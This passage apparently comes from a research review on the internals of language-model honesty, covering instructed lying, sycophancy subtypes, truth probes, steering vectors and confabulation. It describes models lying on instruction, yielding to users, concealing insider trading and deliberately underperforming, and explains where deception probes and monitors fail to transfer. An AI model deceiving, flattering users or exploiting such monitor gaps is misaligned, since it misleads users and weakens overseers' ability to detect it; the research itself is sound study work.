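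The evidence for separating lying from confabulation comes from *Can LLMs Lie?*, in which Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they told the model to lie, asked for the capital of Australia, and used the logit lens to track how the answer formed. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra". At the markers that open the assistant's turn, the predictions shifted between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". The model's final answer was "Melbourne".

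When Huan and colleagues switched off the feed-forward layers at those markers, anywhere from about layer 1 to layer 15, the model tended to tell the truth despite the instruction to lie. The same ablations did little when the prompt asked for the truth. They also blocked attention between particular tokens, and found that information about the subject ("Australia") reaches the markers at around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches them at layers 11 and 12, and the result reaches the last token at around layer 13. They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B, at somewhat later layers.

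They then looked for individual heads, switching off the one that reduced lying the most and repeating the search with that head still off. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads switched off, the model gave false answers when told to lie only about as often as it ordinarily hallucinated. The effect carried over to longer answers. When asked to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

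In this experiment, "hallucination" means the probability of a wrong answer when the model hasn't been asked for one. Suppose a model is wrong 8% of the time normally and 95% of the time when told to lie. If removing 12 heads brings the 95% down to 8%, the model has kept its knowledge but can no longer withhold it. It would presumably have made the remaining errors anyway, so they don't depend on the heads that lying needs. This pattern would be surprising if all false answers had a single source.

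However, Huan and colleagues chose questions that the model ordinarily got wrong less than 10% of the time. They used that error rate as a reference line and did not report how the ablation affected it. If removing the heads had also halved confabulation, the rate would have gone from 8% to 4%, which is easy to miss next to the fall in lying from 95%. A fair test would remove the same heads and count the made-up answers on questions that the model usually gets wrong. The reverse test, which would need an intervention that reduces confabulation without affecting lying, is also missing.

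The heads may also do something more general than lying, such as carrying the instruction to the place where the answer forms. As with the H-neurons, a comparison with harmless instructions would help settle this. Shkolnikov adds that being able to control whether a model's output is truthful doesn't show that the model favours a falsehood because it misleads someone. Lying as defined here requires no such motive, so the 12 heads still count as evidence about instructed lying. They may be irrelevant when there is no instruction to lie.

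Huan and colleagues also plotted the model's activations for true answers, hallucinations and lies. The groups moved further apart in deeper layers, and the hallucinations lay closer to the true answers than the lies did, which fits the idea that a confabulating model is trying to answer correctly. But the lies came from prompts that told the model to lie, and the other two groups from prompts that asked for the truth, so some of the distance reflects the difference in prompts.

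These experiments did not include sycophancy, so they do not show that its mechanism differs from that of lying. The main evidence against separate mechanisms for the two is Pandey's finding that rankings of attention heads for sycophancy and for instructed lying correlate at between 0.73 and 0.93.

### White lies and malicious lies

If lying has its own mechanism, different kinds of lie might also have separate mechanisms. Huan and colleagues built one vector by contrasting white lies with malicious lies, and another by contrasting lies of commission, which assert something false, with lies of omission, which leave out something important. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to tell each kind of lie and steered it towards or away from that kind. The table shows how often the answers were of the requested kind, with 100 test cases for each.

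| Kind of lie requested | No steering | Steered towards it | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |
| Commission | 75% | 95% | 6% |
| Omission | 96% | 98% | 13% |

They concluded that the types of lie are "distinctly separable", but the table supports a weaker claim because it shows only the diagonal of the grid. They also assumed that the two types in each pair are opposite ends of one direction, so steering away from malicious lies means steering towards white ones. A vector like this seems more likely to shift the model between two styles of lying than to control a separate mechanism.

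Sample answers from Huan and colleagues suggest that steering against malice mostly changes the tone. The system prompt described a malicious liar and a user who had baked a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad. Without steering, the model told the user to stick to takeaways. Steered away from malice, it called the cake "divine". When the researchers added honesty steering, it said that the cake had turned out beautifully, "even if it's a bit golden brown". The answer stayed kind and moved slightly closer to the facts. Kindness and truthfulness seem to vary separately, which is compatible with a single lying mechanism that can produce lies in different tones. Huan and colleagues also found a general lying direction. Steering against it raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the prompt told the model to lie.

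### Agreement and praise

The case for dividing sycophancy is stronger. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Suppose a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, answering 6 would be genuine agreement. Calling the user brilliant is sycophantic praise, whatever answer the model gives. The researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology to make sure the praise was excessive.

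The researchers used arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements, and kept only items the model clearly knew. The right answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as any other and had to appear in at least 80% of 50 samples. They computed a direction for each behaviour from the model's activations at the end of the response.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though the directions moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The cosine between the praise direction and each of the other two was below 0.2 at every depth. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

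Steering along each direction mainly changed the behaviour that direction was derived from. In the table, the first number is the change in that behaviour and the second is the largest change in either of the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement vector | Genuine agreement vector | Praise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
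| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried removing each behaviour from the activations by deleting the space spanned by the directions found for it across all nine datasets. Detection of that behaviour then fell to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.44 to 0.55 for sycophantic agreement, while the other two behaviours remained detectable. In the early layers, however, deleting one kind of agreement also made the other harder to detect. Steering one behaviour remained selective after they deleted the spaces for the other two.

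The steering results don't show that genuine and sycophantic agreement have separate mechanisms, because a single general agreement mechanism could produce the same results. The researchers kept only items the model knew, so before steering it already agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. This meant that genuine agreement couldn't rise and sycophantic agreement could barely fall. A vector that made the model agree with everything would therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, while one that made it disagree with everything would lower genuine agreement and barely change sycophantic agreement.

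A test on harder questions, taken from TruthfulQA, avoids this problem. When the user suggested an answer, Qwen3-30B endorsed a false suggestion in 49.8% of its replies and a true one in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered endorsement of false suggestions to 45.3% and of true ones only to 6.0%. Adding the genuine agreement vector raised endorsement of true suggestions to 9.1% and of false ones only to 50.7%. These changes are small for such strong steering, but they fit the pattern that separate mechanisms would produce.

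It is unclear what the two agreement directions represent. "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6" both echo the user, but only the second is true. A model that first represents agreement and later represents falsehood would show the same split that appears between the early and middle layers. If so, the sycophantic agreement direction may contain much of the true/false contrast, which would bring it closer to lying. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe its relation to honesty and deception as an open question.

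The distinction between praise and agreement does not have this difficulty, and behavioural evidence supports it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model took on four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. The personas did about equally well on neutral questions, but after a user challenged their TruthfulQA answers, their accuracy ranged from 81.9% down to 8.7%. How readily a persona changed its factual answers did not reliably predict how favourably it judged the user's work.

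Panickssery and others steered sycophancy with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain how this could work even if sycophancy has separate parts. A vector averaged from examples that mix several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each of them, so it can change them all. Successful steering with such a vector is therefore weak evidence that the behaviours share one mechanism.

### Facts and opinions

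Agreement may itself divide into factual and opinion sycophancy. Baez and colleagues found that the vectors for the two were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B but nearly at right angles in Llama-3.1-8B. The full grid of steering results shows the largest percentage-point change each vector produced in the rate of sycophancy.

| Vector | Gemma-3-12B: factual | Gemma-3-12B: opinion | Llama-3.1-8B: factual | Llama-3.1-8B: opinion |
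|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma the vectors were interchangeable. In Llama the opinion vector was clearly selective, but the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy, so the result is only half of a double dissociation. The factual vector also had a weak effect on factual sycophancy, so it may not have captured that behaviour well. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that incidental features of the data may have affected this vector.

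Probes gave similar results. In Gemma, a probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy detected the other kind with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.91, depending on which it was trained on. In Llama, the factual probe scored 0.91 on facts but 0.61 on opinions, and the opinion probe scored 0.92 on opinions but 0.70 on facts. However, the wording of the replies explains much of the probes' success within each kind. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.97 and 0.91 in Gemma and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. If Llama uses different phrases to give in on facts and on opinions, probes would transfer poorly even if the same mechanism caused it to give in.

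Separating the two kinds of sycophancy did help in Llama. With a single combined vector, the lowest rates that Baez and colleagues could reach without spoiling too many replies were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors, each set to its own strength, they reached 9% and 7%. Two adjustable strengths will usually do at least as well as one, so the improvement for factual sycophancy means little, but halving the rate for opinion sycophancy suggests that the second vector helped.

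Training can also move the two kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, at successive stages of training. Between the base model and the finished assistant, the rate at which a model gave up correct mathematical or medical answers fell by 11 to 23 points, while its rate of agreement with users' opinions rose by 20 to 22 points. In SmolLM3, the first rate fell from 65.9% to 42.6% and the second rose from 71.4% to 91.7%.

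If a single tendency to defer controlled both behaviours, they should probably rise or fall together. But training also improves a model's mathematics and conversational ability, and a model that is surer of its answer may defend it better. A shared tendency to defer could therefore have grown stronger while better knowledge hid its effect on factual questions.

### Less sycophancy or less agreement

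All these experiments assume that a sycophancy vector affects sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether such a vector just makes a model agree less in general. The test presents both sides of a question in separate conversations, such as one with a user who thinks the Earth is flat and one with a user who thinks it is round. A vector specific to sycophancy should not reduce agreement with the user who thinks it is round.

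Buchan asked Llama-3-8B about 25 topics, prompting it to act as a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it mostly agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. On factual topics, it rejected the false side and nearly always accepted the true one. Buchan computed a vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, and added it at layer 8. Agreement on the two-sided topics fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements also fell by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The steered model was less willing to say that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real.

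The vector is therefore not specific to sycophancy, but it reduces some kinds of agreement more than others. Buchan looked for the reason in the activations and found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions, which overlapped about half as much as random halves of the data did. But the vector had almost equal components in both regions, so its geometry did not explain why it reduced one kind of agreement so much more than the other. The regions may also differ simply because one set of conversations was about pets and drinks and the other was about science and history.

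A simpler explanation for the unequal effect is that the model's preference for tea is weaker than its belief in a round Earth. A model can agree with two claims more than 90% of the time even though reversing its answer on one would take much stronger steering. Buchan's data fit this explanation, since the more evenly the model agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering changed its answers, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones.

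The results also depended on the prompt. Removing the instruction to act as a friend cut agreement on the two-sided topics from 93% to 5% before any steering, so there was almost no sycophancy left for the vector to reduce. Adding the vector at half strength under this neutral prompt still cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Under the friendly prompt, the same strength cut it by only 3%.

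This result probably differs from that of Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose sycophantic agreement vector left genuine agreement nearly unchanged, because the two vectors were built from different contrasts. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, which cancelled out part of what the two kinds of agreement share. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so the shared part remained in the vector. Many earlier sycophancy vectors resemble Buchan's because they were built by comparing answers that match the user's view with answers that don't. When one of those vectors changes a second behaviour, the reason may be that it changes agreement in general.

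Not every such vector has this side effect. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B with a standard sycophancy vector and tested the model on eight true and eight false factual claims. It stated the right fact in all 16 cases, both with and without steering. Sixteen claims are too few to rule out a loss as small as Buchan's 14%, and stating the fact is an easier test than agreeing with a user who is right. Buchan also tried to repeat the experiment in Mistral-7B, but the result was uninformative because the vector reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

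Kelkar and colleagues also steered with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic and a judge, which other researchers had built without any data on sycophancy. On questions about philosophical opinions, three critical roles averaged 98% of the standard vector's effect in Qwen and 68% in Gemma 2 27B. Random vectors also had some effect in Qwen, so the roles themselves account for only part of the effect there. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the standard one, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. Two interventions can thus point in unrelated directions and still reduce the same behaviour by a similar amount, possibly because they feed into the same later computation. The low cosines between truthfulness and sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B, and between facts and opinions in Llama-3.1-8B, therefore don't rule out a shared later computation.

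## The view that general and specific truth directions coexist

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have a direction that separates true from false in every setting, separate directions for particular kinds of falsehood, and directions that work for some kinds of truth and not others. If they are right, the single-direction view and the separate-mechanisms view are each partly correct about what a model represents. That would not show which of these directions a model uses when it lies or gives in to a user.

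### Earlier searches for a universal direction

The hypothesis arose from a dispute about truth probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed when they added the word "not" to the statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that the classifier may have detected association between names instead of truth. Among statements such as "Canberra is in Australia", the true ones pair closely associated names. "Canberra is not in Australia" pairs the same names but is false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement has to rely on something other than association, such as truth.

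Model size also seemed to matter. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested them on statements that one number is smaller than another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists the probes' accuracy as 7% in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. It also trained a classifier on the wording alone, and that classifier got every test statement wrong. The smaller model's probe therefore did little better than the wording classifier, while the larger model's probe was close to chance.

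Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and concluded that a universal direction may exist. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded the opposite. They trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B had answered a question correctly. The probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

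### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built seven datasets. The first five cover different kinds of truth, and the last two concern lying.

| Dataset | Counts as true or honest | Counts as false or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
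| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its earlier answer, which an expert user shares | The model drops its earlier answer for the expert user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Told to be dishonest, the assistant states a falsehood | Told to be dishonest, the assistant states a truth |

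Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the first four sets, and the ethical set has about 4,000 examples from an existing collection. The researchers inserted the statements into the assistant's side of a conversation, for example as a reply to "Please tell me a fact," so the model processes the falsehoods in these five sets without having generated them.

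For the sycophancy set, the model first answered science and mathematics questions from MMLU on its own. It then answered them again when a user with impressive credentials, such as a Stanford physics professor, named an answer. If the model switched to that answer, the reply counted as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user named the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement alone. Llama-3.3-70B switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when its first answer was correct or confident.

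The switch may not always be a lie, because the professor may have changed the model's estimate, as Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest.

In the expectation-inverted set, a falsehood is labeled honest if the user asked for one, and a truth is labeled a lie if it defies that request. If lying means stating something the model represents as false, these labels are backwards. A probe that perfectly detected literal falsehood would have an AUROC of 0 on this set, while one that perfectly detected departures from the user's expectations would have an AUROC of 1.

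### Where the probes transferred

Ying and colleagues trained probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, using the average activation over each reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. The definitional probe, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. These probes also transferred to some of the three existing deception tests, in which models lie while playing a role, conceal insider trading or deliberately underperform.

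However, the same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. The sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe reached only about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. Reversing its labels would give 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped.

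The researchers then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They concluded that a general direction exists but that training on one dataset fails to find it. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of transfer, although Pandey found much better transfer from sycophancy to factual statements in three smaller models.

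The weak transfer to sycophancy could mean that the model represents sycophancy as a different kind of falsehood, or that the professor changed the model's mind. In the second case, the model would not represent its answer as false, and a truth probe should not react. The result was nearly the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. This filter ensures that the sycophantic answers are false, but the model may no longer represent them as false when it gives them.

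The questions may also be too different from the training statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports similar failures in tests that didn't involve sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city claims. Many MMLU science questions also take several steps to answer, while the statements about triangles and Peter Pan mostly need a single fact.

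Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction also depends on the prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the one without the question, and transfer between the two formats dropped sharply at some layers. Researchers could separate these effects from sycophancy by testing the factual probes on right and wrong answers to the same science questions, using prompts that include the user's credentials but no opinion. Task difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because transfer was better in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B.

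### Why failed transfer leaves a general direction possible

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a case in which transfer fails even though a general direction exists. They described the activations of Llama-3-8B for ordinary and negated statements with two directions. One, *g*, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The other, *p*, points from false to true in ordinary sentences and from true to false in negated ones:

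*h* ≈ (average for the topic) + *tg* + *tnp*

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose *g* is (1, 0), *p* is (0, 1) and the topic average is zero.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is in Australia (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Canberra is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
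| Canberra is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra is not in Australia (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Both *g* and *p* separate the ordinary sentences, so a probe trained on those alone may learn their sum, (1, 1). Such a probe can't distinguish true from false among the negated sentences. The direction (1, 0) would work on all four, but nothing in the training data favours it. Adding negated sentences to the training data removes the ambiguity.

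Whether a general truth direction appears also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements in Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but by the middle layers they transferred well to negated statements. The balanced pair of directions that Bürger and colleagues described at layer 12 seems to be a stage between these two patterns. An experimenter who looked only at layer 7 might conclude that the model has no general truth direction.

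However, success after joint training doesn't show that the datasets share anything. Suppose factual truth affects only the first number in an activation and sycophancy affects only the second. A probe that adds the two numbers will detect both, even though the model represents them separately. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets performed about as well as one made by adding seven separately trained probes. They took this as evidence that the original directions were nearly orthogonal.

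Testing a probe on a dataset left out of training would help to distinguish a shared direction from a sum of separate ones. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets at a time and found that performance fell substantially on the seventh. Ying and colleagues' joint probe, by contrast, was trained on both sycophancy and expectation-inverted lying. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception, so a direction that works on all ten of their datasets may still fail on others.

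The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth alone, because to score well it must classify "Berlin is the capital of France" as dishonest in an ordinary conversation and as honest when the user has asked for a dishonest statement. It must therefore respond to both the statement and the request. That might suit a monitor designed to ignore harmless role-play, but it would also classify many instructed lies as honest.

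### Comparing directions where activations vary

Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, but in these data nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 200 of them. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions without this affecting their predictions. The Mahalanobis cosine gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary. For probe directions *a* and *b*, it is

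cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) × √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which measures how much each dimension varies and how much the dimensions vary together. If every dimension varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

Suppose activations have two independent dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1, and two probes have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The Mahalanobis cosine weights each dimension by its variance, so its numerator is 9 − 1 = 8 and its denominator is √10 × √10 = 10, which gives 0.8. The probes largely agree because they differ only in the dimension that varies much less. For example, they score the activation (3, 1) at 4 and 2, and the activation (−3, 1) at −2 and −4.

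Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 with the ordinary cosine (R² = 0.35). Probes with low ordinary cosines, such as those for truthfulness and sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B, may therefore still agree substantially.

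In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² above 0.93 in three models, at several layers, and for unrelated tasks such as classifying gender or sentiment. They also showed mathematically why the relationship is so close. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false test examples, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow a bell curve, then

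AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe trained on the test domain separates that domain very well, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes is approximately

*s* / √(4 + *s*²)

When *s* is 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the cosine is 0. When *s* is 1, they are 0.76 and 0.45, and when *s* is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The AUROC rises almost linearly with the cosine.

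The R² of 0.98 is less informative about the model than it looks, because the cosine and the AUROC both express how well a probe separates the test data and would be closely related for almost any concept. The cosine doesn't explain why a factual probe fails on sycophancy. Computing it also requires labelled examples from the test domain, which could be used to test the probe directly. The method is less reliable for directions computed by subtracting averages, which many steering experiments use. For these directions, the R² fell to 0.79.

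### Separating general from specific directions

Joint training can find a direction that works everywhere, but finding one that works in only one domain is harder, because an ordinary probe may mix general and specific information. Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together. Its direction is the first general one.
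2. Ablate that direction in every activation and train another probe on what remains. Repeating this step gives further general directions, all at right angles to one another.
3. Do the same for groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove information that only some domains share.
4. Train a probe on one domain at a time, using what is left. Remove its direction and repeat to find more specific ones.

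The paper's text describes 14 removals before the last step, while its figures show about 21. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also worked well across domains. Most of the specific directions found in the last step were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

The five general directions may reflect fewer than five general mechanisms. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and the first probe uses only the first number. Removing that direction leaves the second number, which still separates the two groups, so the procedure finds a second direction even though their averages differ along only one line. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for erasing a concept and say they chose it because it yields several accurate directions.

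The specific directions may also reflect quirks of the datasets. Gemini wrote many of the false statements by adding "not" or changing a quantity, and a probe could learn these cues without detecting falsehood. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicted truth about as well as chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The same check on the new datasets would show how much of the information specific to them is about truth.

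A second experiment looked for truth directions shared by some domains but not all. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to classify a chosen dataset. After erasing this information for one kind of truth, they trained new probes on the others. These probes still worked in their own domains, but they transferred well to some other domains and failed completely on the rest. The drop in transfer depended on which kind of truth they had erased.

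The researchers then calculated which pattern of shared directions best explained the results, and the largest shares went to directions common to three to six domains, rather than to a direction common to all domains or specific to one. This fits a spectrum from general to specific directions, but it makes the universal direction less central than the joint probe's success might suggest.

### Steering on factual questions

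To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along one general direction and 14 specific ones, including one for sycophancy. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how steering changed the model's preference for the correct answer:

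preference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The researchers subtracted twice a direction from the output of the feed-forward neurons in layer 15. Subtracting the specific directions improved the preference by 0.05 on average. Subtracting the general direction worsened it by 0.07, and subtracting the sycophancy direction worsened it more.

These changes are small. If the correct answer was three times as probable as the wrong one, a change of 0.05 makes it 3.15 times as probable and a change of −0.07 makes it 2.80 times. The effects were largest where the model was already confident in the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one. Steering therefore adjusted the model's confidence and rarely, if ever, corrected a mistake. The helpful directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both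 answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

The test did not measure lying or sycophancy, because its questions gave the model no reason to lie and no user to agree with. The general direction could still reduce lies, and the sycophancy direction could still make a model less likely to abandon a correct answer. Genadi and colleagues' direction did the latter in Llama-3.2-3B without improving the model's first answers. Ying and colleagues also say that the choice of test probably explains the difference, since most of the specific directions came from factual statements while the general one came from a mix of facts and sycophancy.

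Using logistic regression to find the directions may also have mattered. Marks and Tegmark found that directions from logistic regression had less effect on a model's output than directions computed by subtracting averages. Logistic regression can tilt a direction away from truth to avoid interference from another feature, which can help a probe classify statements but make its direction less useful for steering. A probe trained on many domains has more kinds of interference to avoid, so its direction may tilt further.

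### Detection without control

Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods even if it plays no part in causing them. It could be a sum of specific directions, with only those specific directions affecting the model's output. In the earlier example, factual truth affected the first number in an activation and sycophancy affected the second. A monitor that added the two numbers would detect both kinds of falsehood. But steering along the sum on a factual question would also change the second number, and if that change did more harm than the change to the first did good, the answer would get worse. The steering results fit this explanation, because the sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one.

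*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that directions useful for detecting deception do not always control it. However, Herbster and colleagues changed Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour on MASK by steering it with a fairly broad direction. The SimpleQA results do not show whether Ying and colleagues' general direction would steer behaviour as well, or whether its sycophancy component would interfere.

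Even for detection, a general probe may be weaker than a more specific one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, then tested them on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one part of MASK, a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

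Natarajan and colleagues chose the probe for each dataset after seeing how all the candidates performed on it, so 0.797 is an upper limit. A monitor might not reach it in practice, because its developer would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect. The comparison also doesn't rule out a better general probe. Ying and colleagues trained their general probe on examples of every kind of falsehood they tested, whereas Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes only on simple facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.

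## Whether a model represents its confabulations as false

A truth probe can detect a confabulation only if the model represents its made-up answer as false. The same condition must hold for confabulation to share a mechanism with lying, because a model can't override an error that it doesn't represent as one.

Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia may be unsure about "Sydney" without thinking it is wrong. Similarly, a model could carry a signal that it can't answer a question but no signal that its particular answer is false. Answering anyway would be closer to bluffing than to lying.

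Confabulations fall into at least three cases:

| Case | Example | What the model might register |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the fact | It names a capital for Norlandia, an invented country | Nothing, if the name seems familiar |
| It has the fact but fails to use it | It normally answers "Canberra" but says "Sydney" after some irrelevant text | Possibly nothing, if it never retrieves "Canberra" |
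| It registers uncertainty but answers anyway | It carries a signal that Norlandia is unfamiliar and still names a city | That it can't answer, but not necessarily that its answer is false |

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

The best-supported mechanism for missing facts depends on whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every sparse autoencoder feature at the last token of the name:

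score = (share of known entities that activate the feature) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

Some features had high scores for all four entity types, and others had strongly negative scores. In Gemma 2 2B, a known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan", while an unknown-entity feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26.

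Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% and made the model decline to answer about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from all the weights that could write it, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

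The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the model knew the entity.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for the assistant role directly activate "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar entities and known answers suppress this default. Changing the activity of these features could make the model act as if it knew something it didn't, or didn't know something it did. The researchers also found evidence of a misfire that occurred without intervention, in which the model recognised a researcher's name and credited that person with a real paper by other people.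 Recognising the name had apparently suppressed the refusal, although the model couldn't name a paper the researcher had written.

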